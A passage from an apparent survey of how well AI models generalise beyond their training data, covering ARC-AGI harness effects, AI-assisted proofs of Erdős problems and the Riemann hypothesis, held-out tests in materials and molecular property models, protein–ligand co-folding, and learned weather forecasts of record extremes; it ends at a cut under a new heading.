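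Other experiments from 2025 found exceptions. *ProRL*, by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, trained a small model for much longer on more varied tasks and reported successes on problems that the original model failed on every attempt. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Lifan Yuan and colleagues first taught a model a set of invented string operations, then used reinforcement learning on pairs of them. The model improved on longer chains, and the skill carried over to a different task whose basic operations it already knew. Neither training on single operations nor imitating correct solutions to the same pairs had this effect.

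Differences in training and task help explain the apparent conflict between this result and OMEGA's. OMEGA's models were trained on each skill separately and never on combining them, while Yuan and colleagues' models were trained to combine skills, as were the meta-learning models in Lake and Baroni's work. OMEGA's problems also required merging two skills into one method, but a chain of string operations only requires using the first output as the second input.

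*Composition-RL* trained models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on chained problems. The 4-billion model came to solve about three quarters of the ordinary training problems on every attempt, and problems that a model always solves, like those it always fails, give no training signal. Chaining them made them useful again. With the same number of problems, average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 16.6% with ordinary training to 18.8% for this model, and from 15.5% to 30.1% for the largest. The gains were smaller on general knowledge (about 2 points) and science (about 5 points). Because the mathematics tests are ordinary competition problems, the result shows that practice at chaining makes models more capable, but not that they can combine skills they have only met separately.

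### ARC-AGI

François Chollet designed ARC, later renamed ARC-AGI-1, so that practice would help as little as possible (*On the Measure of Intelligence*, 2019). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, built from ideas such as symmetry and counting that people grasp without schooling. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles. A preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024, or 87.5% with far more computing, and the best models now score about 98%.

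ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with harder grids. The best entry in that year's contest, which strictly limited computing power, scored 24%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series. Large commercial models have since scored well above this. ARC Prize also noticed a sign of domain contamination. The test presents the grids as numbers and never mentions colours, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers in its reasoning. The model had evidently learned about this kind of puzzle, even if it had not seen the test items.

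ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games without instructions. A player has to act to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, and scores higher by using fewer actions. The best model at launch scored about 0.5%. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different results for one model on non-public games.

| GPT-6 Astra, by reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
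|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A harness is the software that passes information between the model and the game. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories. Neither feature adds information about the games, so the gap is mostly due to memory. Earlier models may have scored low partly for the same reason. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the effect of these features on GPT-5.6 Sol.

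Models should be compared using the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement. Strands Agents claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% with its own harness, against 30.16% on the leaderboard, but a vendor's figure for its own product needs independent confirmation.

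On 96% of levels, Astra with the Provider Adapter used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, which is hard to explain by trial and error. It kept notes on objects, rules and plans in a shorthand it made up as it played. This is strong evidence that a model can work out the rules of a game it has not played before.

It is less clear how far these games are from the training data, because outsiders cannot tell how much Astra was trained on similar games. The series' designers also look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for models, and move on to new ones once models catch up, so a low score at launch is partly a result of selection, as it was for ImageNet-A. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence, and notes that the games, unlike most of the real world, have fixed mechanics and definite goals.

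### Problems without a known solution

The solution to an unsolved mathematical problem cannot be in a model's training data, because no one has found it. Thomas Bloom's website lists 1,217 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, of which 652 were marked open in August 2026. However, a problem can be marked open even though its solution has been published. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that the model had found published solutions that he did not know about.

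Checking a new proof is also slow for experts, so recent tests use Lean, a programming language in which software can verify every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which searches for Lean proofs, solved 9 of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) reviewed these nine statements in *FrontierMath Erdős* and found that they cover seven problems, four of which were unambiguously resolved.

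Announcements like this are hard to interpret because they often leave out failures, costs and help from mathematicians. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore fixed the problems and the budget in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that he considered the most interesting and difficult, each important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with $300, 72 hours and an offline library of mathematics papers up to 2022. In the results reported in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

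This design passes the exposure check for exact solutions, since none existed when the models were trained. It also passes the selection check, because the score counts every attempt in the main run. But the score may understate mathematical ability, since a model also has to translate its argument into Lean. An OpenAI model's earlier disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the paper could cite.

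Further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and varying setups, raised the total to five conjectures at a cost of over $220,000.

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Distinct arguments, on first inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | 1 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | 3 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | 3 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | 1 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | 1 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. Powers of two, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, have this property, but so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the best sets known, the largest number had been about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be made as small as one likes.

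Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. The earlier result of 2 of 68 is still the cleaner measurement because the number of attempts and their cost are known. But it tested one model at one time on a small budget, so it does not set an upper limit on what models can solve.

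The largest result came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the 17-million-line proof a day later. Rubinstein (2026) independently repeated the check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* and found no errors.

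The Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis could not have been copied from anywhere, but it is a less informative test of a model than the Erdős run because an expert took part throughout. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge directed the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances involving some mathematics beyond his command. Nobody has published how many other attempts failed or what they cost.

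### Known methods or new ones

A new problem can be solvable with familiar techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes contamination as a matter of degree. At one end, the solution is already in the literature and the model reproduces it. Towards the other end, the model recombines known results in ways that can amount to real research. Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems that AI solved were obscure and could be solved with straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. He makes exceptions for a few famous ones, including the unit distance conjecture, which mathematicians had worked on for decades.

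The reply is fair, but it concedes a good deal, because combining familiar methods in a way nobody had thought of is compositional generalisation. The 7-billion-parameter model in OMEGA mostly failed to show this ability, and human mathematicians do much of their work this way. The reply does rule out treating every solved problem as evidence that a model can invent methods. *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026), a news report on AlphaProof Nexus, notes that the system's successes came in fields that already had a large library of formal results, and that it still could not solve problems requiring extensive new theory.

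It is harder to tell whether the Riemann proof recombines known methods or goes beyond them. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, which suggests recombination on a very large scale. But in August, Claude improved a known lower limit on the share of zeros that obey the hypothesis, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from any of those approaches to the hypothesis itself. If he was right, the November proof needed something that the August work lacked, though this could be another known method. Maynard has since said that no human yet fully understands the proof.

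Tracing every step of a proof to its source would help to settle such cases. Rubinstein has begun this by listing the published results that the Lean proof uses. His draft explanation reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements but does not yet prove them in readable form. If experts find a central step in the proof that has no precedent, and others then use it to solve different problems, that would be good evidence of a new method. Repeated solutions are more ambiguous evidence. Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, so it was not retrieving one stored proof, but a problem with three quick solutions may also have been easy to solve with existing techniques.

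Predictions made before a problem is solved are more convincing than judgements made afterwards, when any step can look obvious. For each open problem, specialists could list which known methods they think might work and which cannot, then later compare the solution with that list. Bloom's selection partly does this, since he expected solutions to most of his 68 problems to contain important new ideas but warned that some might be surprisingly simple.

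The most direct test would be to withhold a technique from training, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues withheld renditions from their image models. Researchers could train one model on mathematics written before the technique was discovered and a second on an equally large sample that includes it, then give both models the problems that the technique first solved. If only the second model succeeded, this would show that the first needed to see the technique in training. If both succeeded, the first would have found the technique, or an alternative to it, without seeing it in training. This would be very expensive at the scale of current models, and researchers would also have to remove later texts that mention the technique in passing.

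## Held-out elements, molecules and proteins

Researchers can withhold a whole kind of example from training much more easily in chemistry and materials science than with large language models, because the main databases are public and many models are small enough to retrain hundreds of times. These tests also matter a great deal in those fields, because a chemist looking for a new drug or battery material wants a compound unlike the known ones, with either a new structure or a property value beyond any yet measured. A model that is accurate only for compounds similar to its training data is of little use in that search.

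Random splits hide this weakness because chemists make compounds in series. If a company has made 50 variants of a molecule, a random split that holds back a fifth of the data puts about 40 of them in the training set and 10 in the test set, so every test variant has close relatives in training. *Time-Split Cross-Validation as a Method for Estimating the Goodness of Prospective Prediction* (2013), by Robert Sheridan of the drug company Merck, found that random splits overestimated how well models would predict new compounds, while leaving out whole classes of molecules underestimated it. Training on older compounds and testing on newer ones gave the most realistic estimate.

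In *Can machine learning identify the next high-temperature superconductor?* (2018), Bryce Meredig and colleagues proposed a leave-one-group-out test for materials. An algorithm sorted materials into clusters, and models trained on all but one cluster had to predict the properties of materials in the one left out. The models did much worse than on random splits. But someone has to choose the groups in such a test, and a group that looks new to a chemist may be easy for a model to predict.

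### Leaving out one element at a time

Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran more than 700 such tests. They used three databases of materials with properties calculated by quantum simulation, JARVIS (76,000 entries), the Materials Project (146,000) and OQMD (about a million). In each test they held out every material containing a particular element, or any element from one row or column of the periodic table, or every crystal with a particular symmetry. The models mainly had to predict formation energy, the energy gained or lost when a compound forms from its elements, which helps determine whether the compound is stable.

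The comparison covered five types of model. Random forests and boosted trees used hand-designed features. GMP, a neural network, used a description of the electron density, and ALIGNN, a graph network, used the atoms and the bonds between them. LLM-Prop, a language model, used a text description of the crystal.

On the Materials Project, ALIGNN achieved an R² above 0.95 in 85% of tests that left one element out of training, compared with 68% for boosted trees. ALIGNN scored 0.95 to 0.97 even with no element from the fourth, fifth or sixth row of the periodic table in training. Held-out symmetry groups were easier, and ALIGNN scored above 0.95 for every space group, the finest of the three symmetry classes.

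These results are less surprising because most of the models receive each element's electronegativity, row and column, or something equivalent. If magnesium is missing from the training data, they can still learn from beryllium and calcium in the same column, and from sodium and aluminium on either side. LLM-Prop has no such information, because it treats each element's name as a separate symbol, and it was the worst model on most of the single-element tests despite good scores on random splits. With suitable features, even a small dataset was enough. When Li and colleagues kept only about 1,200 structures made from the six metals from chromium to copper, boosted trees scored 0.87 to 0.93 on the metal left out, compared with 0.93 on a random split.

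Another reason the symmetry tests were easy is that a slight distortion turns a cubic crystal into one of a different class. Removing all the cubic crystals therefore leaves nearly identical structures in the training data. Grouping crystals by overall resemblance instead made the test stricter, but ALIGNN's R² stayed above 0.95 for every group except the Heusler-like structures, where it was 0.86.

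An R² of 0.95 is also a lenient standard here. It leaves 5% of the variance unexplained, whereas ALIGNN's 0.996 on a random split leaves 0.4%. If the energies vary equally in both tests, the typical error at 0.95 is about 3.5 times as large (√(5/0.4)). A compound's stability often depends on differences of less than 0.1 electronvolts per atom, so a model could pass this test and still recommend the wrong compounds.

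The models failed mainly on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. For hydrogen and fluorine, R² was below zero, which is worse than predicting the average every time. The predictions still put compounds in roughly the right order, with a correlation of 0.7 for hydrogen compounds and 0.9 for oxygen compounds. R² can be negative despite a high correlation if the errors are all in the same direction. For example, a model that overestimates every compound's energy by twice the standard deviation of the true energies ranks the compounds perfectly but has an R² of 1 − 2² = −3. All five models overestimated the energies of hydrogen and fluorine compounds, and a simple correction fitted to a few known compounds might remove much of that error.

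### A map of the training data

To explain why some held-out groups were easy and others hard, Li and colleagues measured how densely the training data cover the region around each test material. They took the representation that a trained network gives each material and compressed it to two numbers with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. They then placed a bell curve K over each of the n training materials on this map. The density at a test point x is the average height of those curves,

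p(x) = (1/n) Σ K(x − xᵢ),

and a material counts as outside the covered region if p(x) is below 0.001.

| Left out of training | Database | Test materials inside the covered region |
|---|---|---|
| Magnesium | JARVIS | 76% |
| Oxygen | JARVIS | 13% |
| Hydrogen | OQMD | 13% |
| Fifth row of the periodic table | Materials Project | 93% |
| Structures with five or more elements | Materials Project | 92% |

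R² was above 0.9 for the few oxygen compounds inside the region covered by the training data and close to 0 for those outside it. For hydrogen compounds inside the region, R² was 0.8. Poor performance on these elements therefore came mostly from materials that the training data did not cover.

The last row of the table bears on a well-known claim about GNoME, a set of graph networks that Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind used to propose hundreds of thousands of new stable crystals. The networks accurately predicted the energies of structures with five or more elements, although none were in the training data. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023) presented this as an emergent ability that comes with scale.

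Li and colleagues dispute that interpretation. In their version of the test, ALIGNN's error on structures with five or more elements was lower than its error on a random sample of simpler ones. It also fell steadily as the training set grew, without the sudden improvement that "emergent" usually implies. Earlier work had shown that boosted trees could do the same. There is a physical reason to expect this, since interactions in a complex compound resemble those in simpler ones. A five-element compound contains only ten different pairs of elements, and two-element compounds can supply examples of all ten.

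More training data did not improve predictions for compounds outside the region the data covered. When Li and colleagues increased the OQMD training set from 10,000 materials to a million, none of them containing hydrogen, ALIGNN's error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold, while its error on ordinary test materials kept falling. The errors on hydrogen compounds were centred near zero with the smaller set and shifted upwards with more data. On the Materials Project, the error on fluorine compounds grew as the training set went from 100 to 100,000 materials. The errors probably grew because the model fitted relations that hold among the other elements more and more closely, though Li and colleagues leave the root cause open.

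### How far to trust the map

The map has only two dimensions, so Balestriero and colleagues' warning about compression applies to it. Materials that are far apart in the full representation may land close together on the map, so the 92% could be too high. That figure also depends on the threshold of 0.001, which another researcher might set differently.

ALIGNN also learned its representation from the same task, so it could place an unfamiliar material among familiar ones, like the cow on the beach in the NICO example. This does not seem to have happened often, because predictions inside the covered region were mostly good. For the fifth row of the periodic table, Li and colleagues made the map from hand-designed features, and 93% of the test materials were still inside the covered region. They acknowledge that density predicts error only on average.

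The argument against emergence does not depend on the map. If a model makes smaller errors on the supposedly unfamiliar structures than on familiar ones, and a much simpler model also succeeds, the test is a poor measure of extrapolation. However, Li and colleagues did not retrain GNoME, so they have shown that the test is easy, but not that GNoME cannot extrapolate. A compound of five elements can be a discovery for chemists even if predicting its energy required only interpolation.

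Their model selection has a small flaw. They tuned each model once on a random sample of the whole database, which included the groups they later held out. The effect is probably minor because they used the same settings for every test.

### Property values beyond the training range

Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *BOOM*, held out molecules with unusual property values, rather than changing the inputs by leaving out an element. They did so because searches for better molecules often seek values higher or lower than any on record. For each of 10 calculated properties, they estimated how common each value was and set aside the molecules with the rarest values, at the low and high ends. They then compared 15 models on these molecules and on a random sample of the rest.

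Even the best model's error was on average three times as large on the extreme molecules, and no model did well on all 10 properties. When a model failed, the plot of its predictions against the true values was typically an S-shaped curve. The models placed extreme molecules towards the correct end of the range, but their predictions levelled off near the edge of the training values, much like those of object size in the synthetic images.

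An ordinary R² would hide this failure because the two ends are far apart. Suppose the true values lie close to −10 and +10, and a model predicts −5 for every molecule in the low group and +5 for every molecule in the high group. Its R² is about 1 − 5²/10² = 0.75, although it cannot distinguish the molecules within either group. Antoniuk and colleagues therefore calculated R² separately for each end and averaged the two.

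Certain models came close to their ordinary performance by this measure on density, heat of formation, heat capacity and zero-point energy (the vibrational energy a molecule has even at absolute zero). Heat capacity and zero-point energy grow roughly with the number of atoms, so a network that adds up contributions from atoms is suited to extrapolating them. On extreme densities, the error was about twice its ordinary level for models given the positions of the atoms in space, and seven times for models given the molecule as a line of text. No model did well on the dipole moment or on the three properties that describe electron energy levels. Antoniuk and colleagues suggest that this is because none of the inputs describes the electrons explicitly.

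Pretraining on large collections of molecules reduced the error of three chemical language models by 12% to 35% on ordinary molecules, but barely changed it on extreme ones. In another experiment, researchers pretrained a graph network on one property of all the molecules, including the test molecules, and then fine-tuned it on a second property. This improved its predictions when the two properties were strongly correlated but worsened them when the correlation was below 0.35, so exposure to the test molecules was not enough by itself.

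Tuning the settings on the extreme molecules themselves cut the error by 60% for density and 50% for zero-point energy. A real user could not choose settings this way, and the same is true of test-domain tuning in DomainBed.

### How a small molecule fits a protein

Most drugs work by binding to a protein, usually in a hollow on its surface called a pocket. The small molecule that binds is the ligand, and its position and shape in the pocket are its pose. Traditional docking programs start from a known protein structure, try many poses and score each one with a formula based on physics. Co-folding models, such as AlphaFold3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2, take only the protein's sequence of amino acids and the ligand's chemical formula, and predict the structure of both together. They learn from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures.

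Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested AlphaFold3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1 on Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of 2,600 structures released after the models' training cutoff of 30 September 2021. A late release date rules out exact copies in training, but many new structures closely resemble old ones, so they searched the older structures for the closest match to each test case. They measured similarity by multiplying the percentage of the pocket that the two structures share by the percentage overlap between their ligands in shape and chemistry. A pocket match of 90% with a ligand overlap of 20% gives a similarity of 18%, so a familiar pocket with an unfamiliar pose counts as new.

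A prediction counted as correct if the ligand's atoms were on average within 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions and it reproduced the contacts between ligand and protein. All four models succeeded less often on complexes that were less similar to the training data. The trend remained when Škrinjar and colleagues kept only one structure from each cluster of similar complexes. Many of the successes at low similarity involved ligands, like the cofactors that cells use in thousands of proteins, that occur often in the training data but in other pockets.

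Accuracy on the cases least similar to the training data is still well above zero. In *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026), AlphaFold3 correctly placed 26 of the 90 ligands with similarity below 20 (28.9%), ESMFold2 placed 25 (27.8%), Protenix 19 (21.1%) and OpenDDE 14 (15.6%). Such cases are rare, so they have little effect on pooled scores. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* page describes a version of the benchmark that leaves out the common ligands. In that version, 76 of the 2,073 test systems have a similarity below 20 and 71% have a similarity of 50 or more.

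Boltz-2 was trained on structures up to June 2023, a later cutoff that added more than 25,000 entries. This moved more test cases into the familiar groups but did not appear to improve accuracy on unfamiliar ones. In *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For*, Walters reports the same weakness in two newer models, PEARL and OF3p. An earlier benchmark, *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein-ligand docking* (2024), had also found that co-folding generally beat docking but had difficulty with new binding poses.

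*PoseX* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods and grouped the proteins by how closely their pockets resembled any published before 2022. It tested each protein with ligands from several experimental structures. Docking programs received the protein in the shape it had when bound to a different ligand, as they would in practice.

| Mean error in ligand position (ångströms) | Similar pockets (96 proteins) | Dissimilar pockets (13 proteins) |
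|---|---|---|
| Chai-1, co-folding | 2.36 | 5.72 |
| Protenix, co-folding | 2.53 | 6.30 |
| TankBind, docking network | 4.79 | 7.31 |
| Uni-Mol Docking V2, docking network | 2.08 | 3.04 |
| SurfDock, docking network | 1.56 | 2.39 |

Physics-based programs such as Glide had almost the same error in both groups and beat most of the learned methods on dissimilar pockets, although they were less accurate overall. SurfDock, a learned method, also kept most of its accuracy. But users must give SurfDock and Uni-Mol Docking V2 the pocket's location, whereas Chai-1 and Protenix have to find it, so the table does not compare them on equal terms.

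Thirteen proteins are also very few for comparing means. If each protein counts equally, a single protein where Chai-1 put the ligand about 44 ångströms too far away (roughly on the other side of a medium-sized protein) would account for the whole rise in the mean from 2.36 to 5.72. Correlations over all the test cases are better evidence. The correlation between pocket similarity and error was −0.53 for Chai-1 and 0.02 for Glide.

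### Familiar proteins or familiar ligands

Škrinjar and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to new ligand poses in otherwise familiar proteins. Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay (2026), in *MIRAGE*, attribute the dependence to the protein instead. They studied predictions of binding strength (affinity) and counted the structures from each protein's family in PDBbind, a public collection, up to 2019. They defined a family as a group of proteins whose sequences are at least about 30% identical.

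For each method, they calculated the correlation between predicted and measured affinity in families with more than 300 structures and subtracted the correlation in families with only one. They used the same range of affinities for both groups, because a wider range would raise the correlation by itself.

| Method | Correlation in large families minus correlation in families of one |
|---|---|
| Nesso-1, co-folding | +0.45 |
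| smina, docking formula | +0.13 |
| Most similar ligands, trained without the test family | −0.04 |
| Random forest, trained without the test family | −0.08 |

The two methods at the bottom never trained on the family they were tested on. Neither did better on well-studied families, as both should have if those families were simply easier. Nesso-1's accuracy did not rise with the similarity of the ligand to known ones. In families with at most five structures, the random forest scored 0.41 and Nesso-1 0.32. Boltz-2 showed a similar pattern, but on only 373 complexes, too few for a firm conclusion about the smallest and largest families.

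A random split would have hidden all of this, because on such a split, predicting the average affinity of each protein's family gave a correlation of 0.56, close to the 0.59 of a co-folding model. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues call family size only a proxy, since outsiders cannot reconstruct the private training sets and large families may differ from small ones in other ways.

The two explanations may be compatible, because the studies measured different things. Škrinjar and colleagues scored poses, and most of their test proteins were familiar. Once similarity reached 30, the closest training structure shared over 60% of the protein's sequence on average, so they had little chance of detecting the effect of a new protein family. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues scored affinity, and measured ligand similarity by chemical structure rather than pose. A model could need familiar poses to predict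 poses and familiar proteins to predict affinity.

New families are difficult partly because an input is missing. Co-folding models usually receive an alignment, a list of related sequences from other species that carries information about which amino acids touch. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues ran Boltz-2 without alignments on 50 proteins from single-member families and 50 from large families. It placed 2% of ligands correctly in the first group and 66% in the second. With alignments and the same trained weights, it placed 46% correctly in the first group and still 66% in the second. Memorised structures cannot explain the rise in the first group, because only the input changed.

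### Blind contests and new structures

The strongest evidence of transfer in this field comes from CASP, a contest held every two years to predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published, so no one can train on the answers or use them to choose a model. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 across all targets. It scored 87 on the hardest group, proteins without a similar structure in the public archive, on which earlier methods had done far worse. The proteins were new in structure but usually not in sequence, because AlphaFold2 also used alignments of related sequences. Its accuracy dropped sharply when an alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences.

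Blind tests of ligand poses are harder to interpret. Škrinjar and colleagues note that the 2024 round of CASP obtained unpublished complexes from drug companies, but it had few targets, many of them had close matches in the public archive, and most deep learning methods did not take part. *Evaluation of Physics-Based Pose Prediction and the Role of Receptor Flexibility* discusses another blind challenge, on a viral enzyme called the main protease, in which several entries based on co-folding were correct more than 80% of the time. But a baseline that ignored the protein and fitted each ligand onto known poses of similar ligands reached about 70%, so most of that success was possible without modelling the protein.

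Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that co-folding can handle new ligands in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*. They had determined, but not published, structures of 551 ligands bound to Mac1, a coronavirus protein. For the 489 structures of sufficient quality, AlphaFold3 and Chai-1 predictions were within 2 ångströms of the correct pose about 70% of the time, compared with 53% for Boltz-2 and 40% for the docking program DOCK3.7. AlphaFold3's error was not meaningfully related to a ligand's similarity to those in the training data, and some predictions for ligands with low similarity were within 1 ångström of the correct pose.

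The protein was familiar, however, because up to 326 of the laboratory's earlier Mac1 ligands were public before the training cutoffs. Most of the new ligands also share one of a few cores with older ones and differ in what is attached to it. The result therefore shows transfer to new ligands in a known pocket, which is what chemists need when they improve an existing candidate, but not transfer to a new protein. The models also did not reliably predict how a ligand can reshape the pocket. A loop of the protein had swung open in 20 structures, and AlphaFold3 predicted none of these openings. It predicted 4 of the 19 twists in the protein's backbone, and also predicted twists in eight structures that had none.

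These errors are consistent with a model that has partly learned physics and partly memorised its training data. In *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, Hasyim (2026) used a sampling method from molecular simulation to explore the rarer shapes that Boltz-2 can produce. The model produced physically reasonable changes of shape, but favoured states close to the crystal structures in its training data.

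A chemist with a new target cannot use the similarity score from Runs N' Poses to decide which predictions to trust, because calculating it requires the true pose. The models' own confidence scores are also weak guides. Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, examined seven models that each generated 25 poses per ligand. Where some poses were right and others wrong, picking the pose with the highest confidence score succeeded 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for picking at random.

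Agreement among the 25 poses was more informative. For each pose, Broster and colleagues took the distances to the three most similar others, capped each at 2 ångströms, and divided by 2. Their score is 1 minus the average, so it is 0.75 if all those distances are 0.5 ångströms. A correct prediction had a higher score than an incorrect one 87% of the time, compared with 76% for the confidence score. The agreement score also beat all three measures of similarity to the training data, including the one that requires the true pose. The agreement score fails when a model repeats the same mistake in every sample, which could happen if the model favours the protein shapes in its training data.

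## Weather forecasts beyond the historical record

Weather produces new test data every day, and some of it exceeds anything in the archive. A model trained on data up to 2017 cannot have learned from the heatwaves of 2020, so researchers can test it on them without having to hold out any data. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, note that heat records over land are now broken several times more often than they would be in a stable climate. Researchers can also compare machine learning forecasts with those of physics-based models, a strong baseline that most fields lack. Physics-based models calculate the future state of the atmosphere from its equations of motion, which work the same way above a historical maximum as below it.

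Learned models replace most of that calculation with a neural network. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. The network receives the state of the global atmosphere, predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later, and then takes its own prediction as the next input. It is trained on about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The most common reanalysis is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

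Neural networks now forecast the weather better, on average, than physics-based models. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, cite Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which beat ECMWF's main forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. Such averages mostly reflect ordinary days. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) also points out that learned models still depend on physics-based ones for their training data and usually for their starting conditions.

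### Withheld cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested how removing strong storms from the training data affects a model's forecasts of such storms. A gray swan is an extreme event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the historical record. They trained four versions of FourCastNet, an early learned weather model, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One version was trained on all the data, one without any tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, one without those storms in the North Atlantic, and one without those in the western Pacific. They then tested each version on category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

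All versions of the model were about equally accurate on global weather. The version trained without any strong cyclones could not accurately forecast category 5 storms, so it had not extrapolated from weaker ones. The versions trained without strong cyclones in a single ocean basin had some skill at forecasting them there, presumably because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere. This is the cleanest evidence in the field because the researchers controlled the training data, but it covers only one model, which newer ones now outperform.

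The same group's *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. The storm's rainfall was about twice the highest in the training data for that region, yet GraphCast forecast it accurately eight days ahead. FuXi, another learned model, predicted the storm but underestimated its rainfall. The researchers attribute GraphCast's success to translocation, meaning that it had learned from similar storms of equal or greater strength in other regions. They found no evidence that it had extrapolated from weaker storms.

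*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a more favourable result for StormGen, a model that generates a storm's rainfall from its initial stage. The researchers set a boundary for extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, and withheld all 96 storm windows beyond it from training, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen then generated 32 versions of each withheld storm, and many of them lay beyond the boundary. However, the researchers had set the model to generate storms of an extreme type, which they defined from the training data. The test therefore shows that StormGen can generate storms outside its training range, but not that it can predict which real storms will become that extreme.

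### Record heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of learned models on record-breaking weather. The researchers divided the land surface outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells and found the highest and lowest values in each cell for each calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020, ERA5 contained 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind. Neighbouring cells often belong to the same event, so there were far fewer independent events.

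This definition meets the distance check, since Zhang and colleagues fixed it from past data. It is also stricter than the convex hull, because any value beyond the highest or lowest training value of a single variable lies outside the hull. But the record is in the weather the model has to predict, and the weather map it receives two days earlier may be unremarkable. In this respect the test is more like the one on molecules with extreme properties than the ones on missing elements.

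Zhang and colleagues compared HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, with the learned models GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather, which are deterministic, meaning they give a single value for each place and time. Most of the learned models beat HRES on average over all days, but HRES had smaller errors on all three kinds of record at almost every forecast range. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated their size. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the highest value in the training data for that location. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

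### Why a perfect forecast looks too cold

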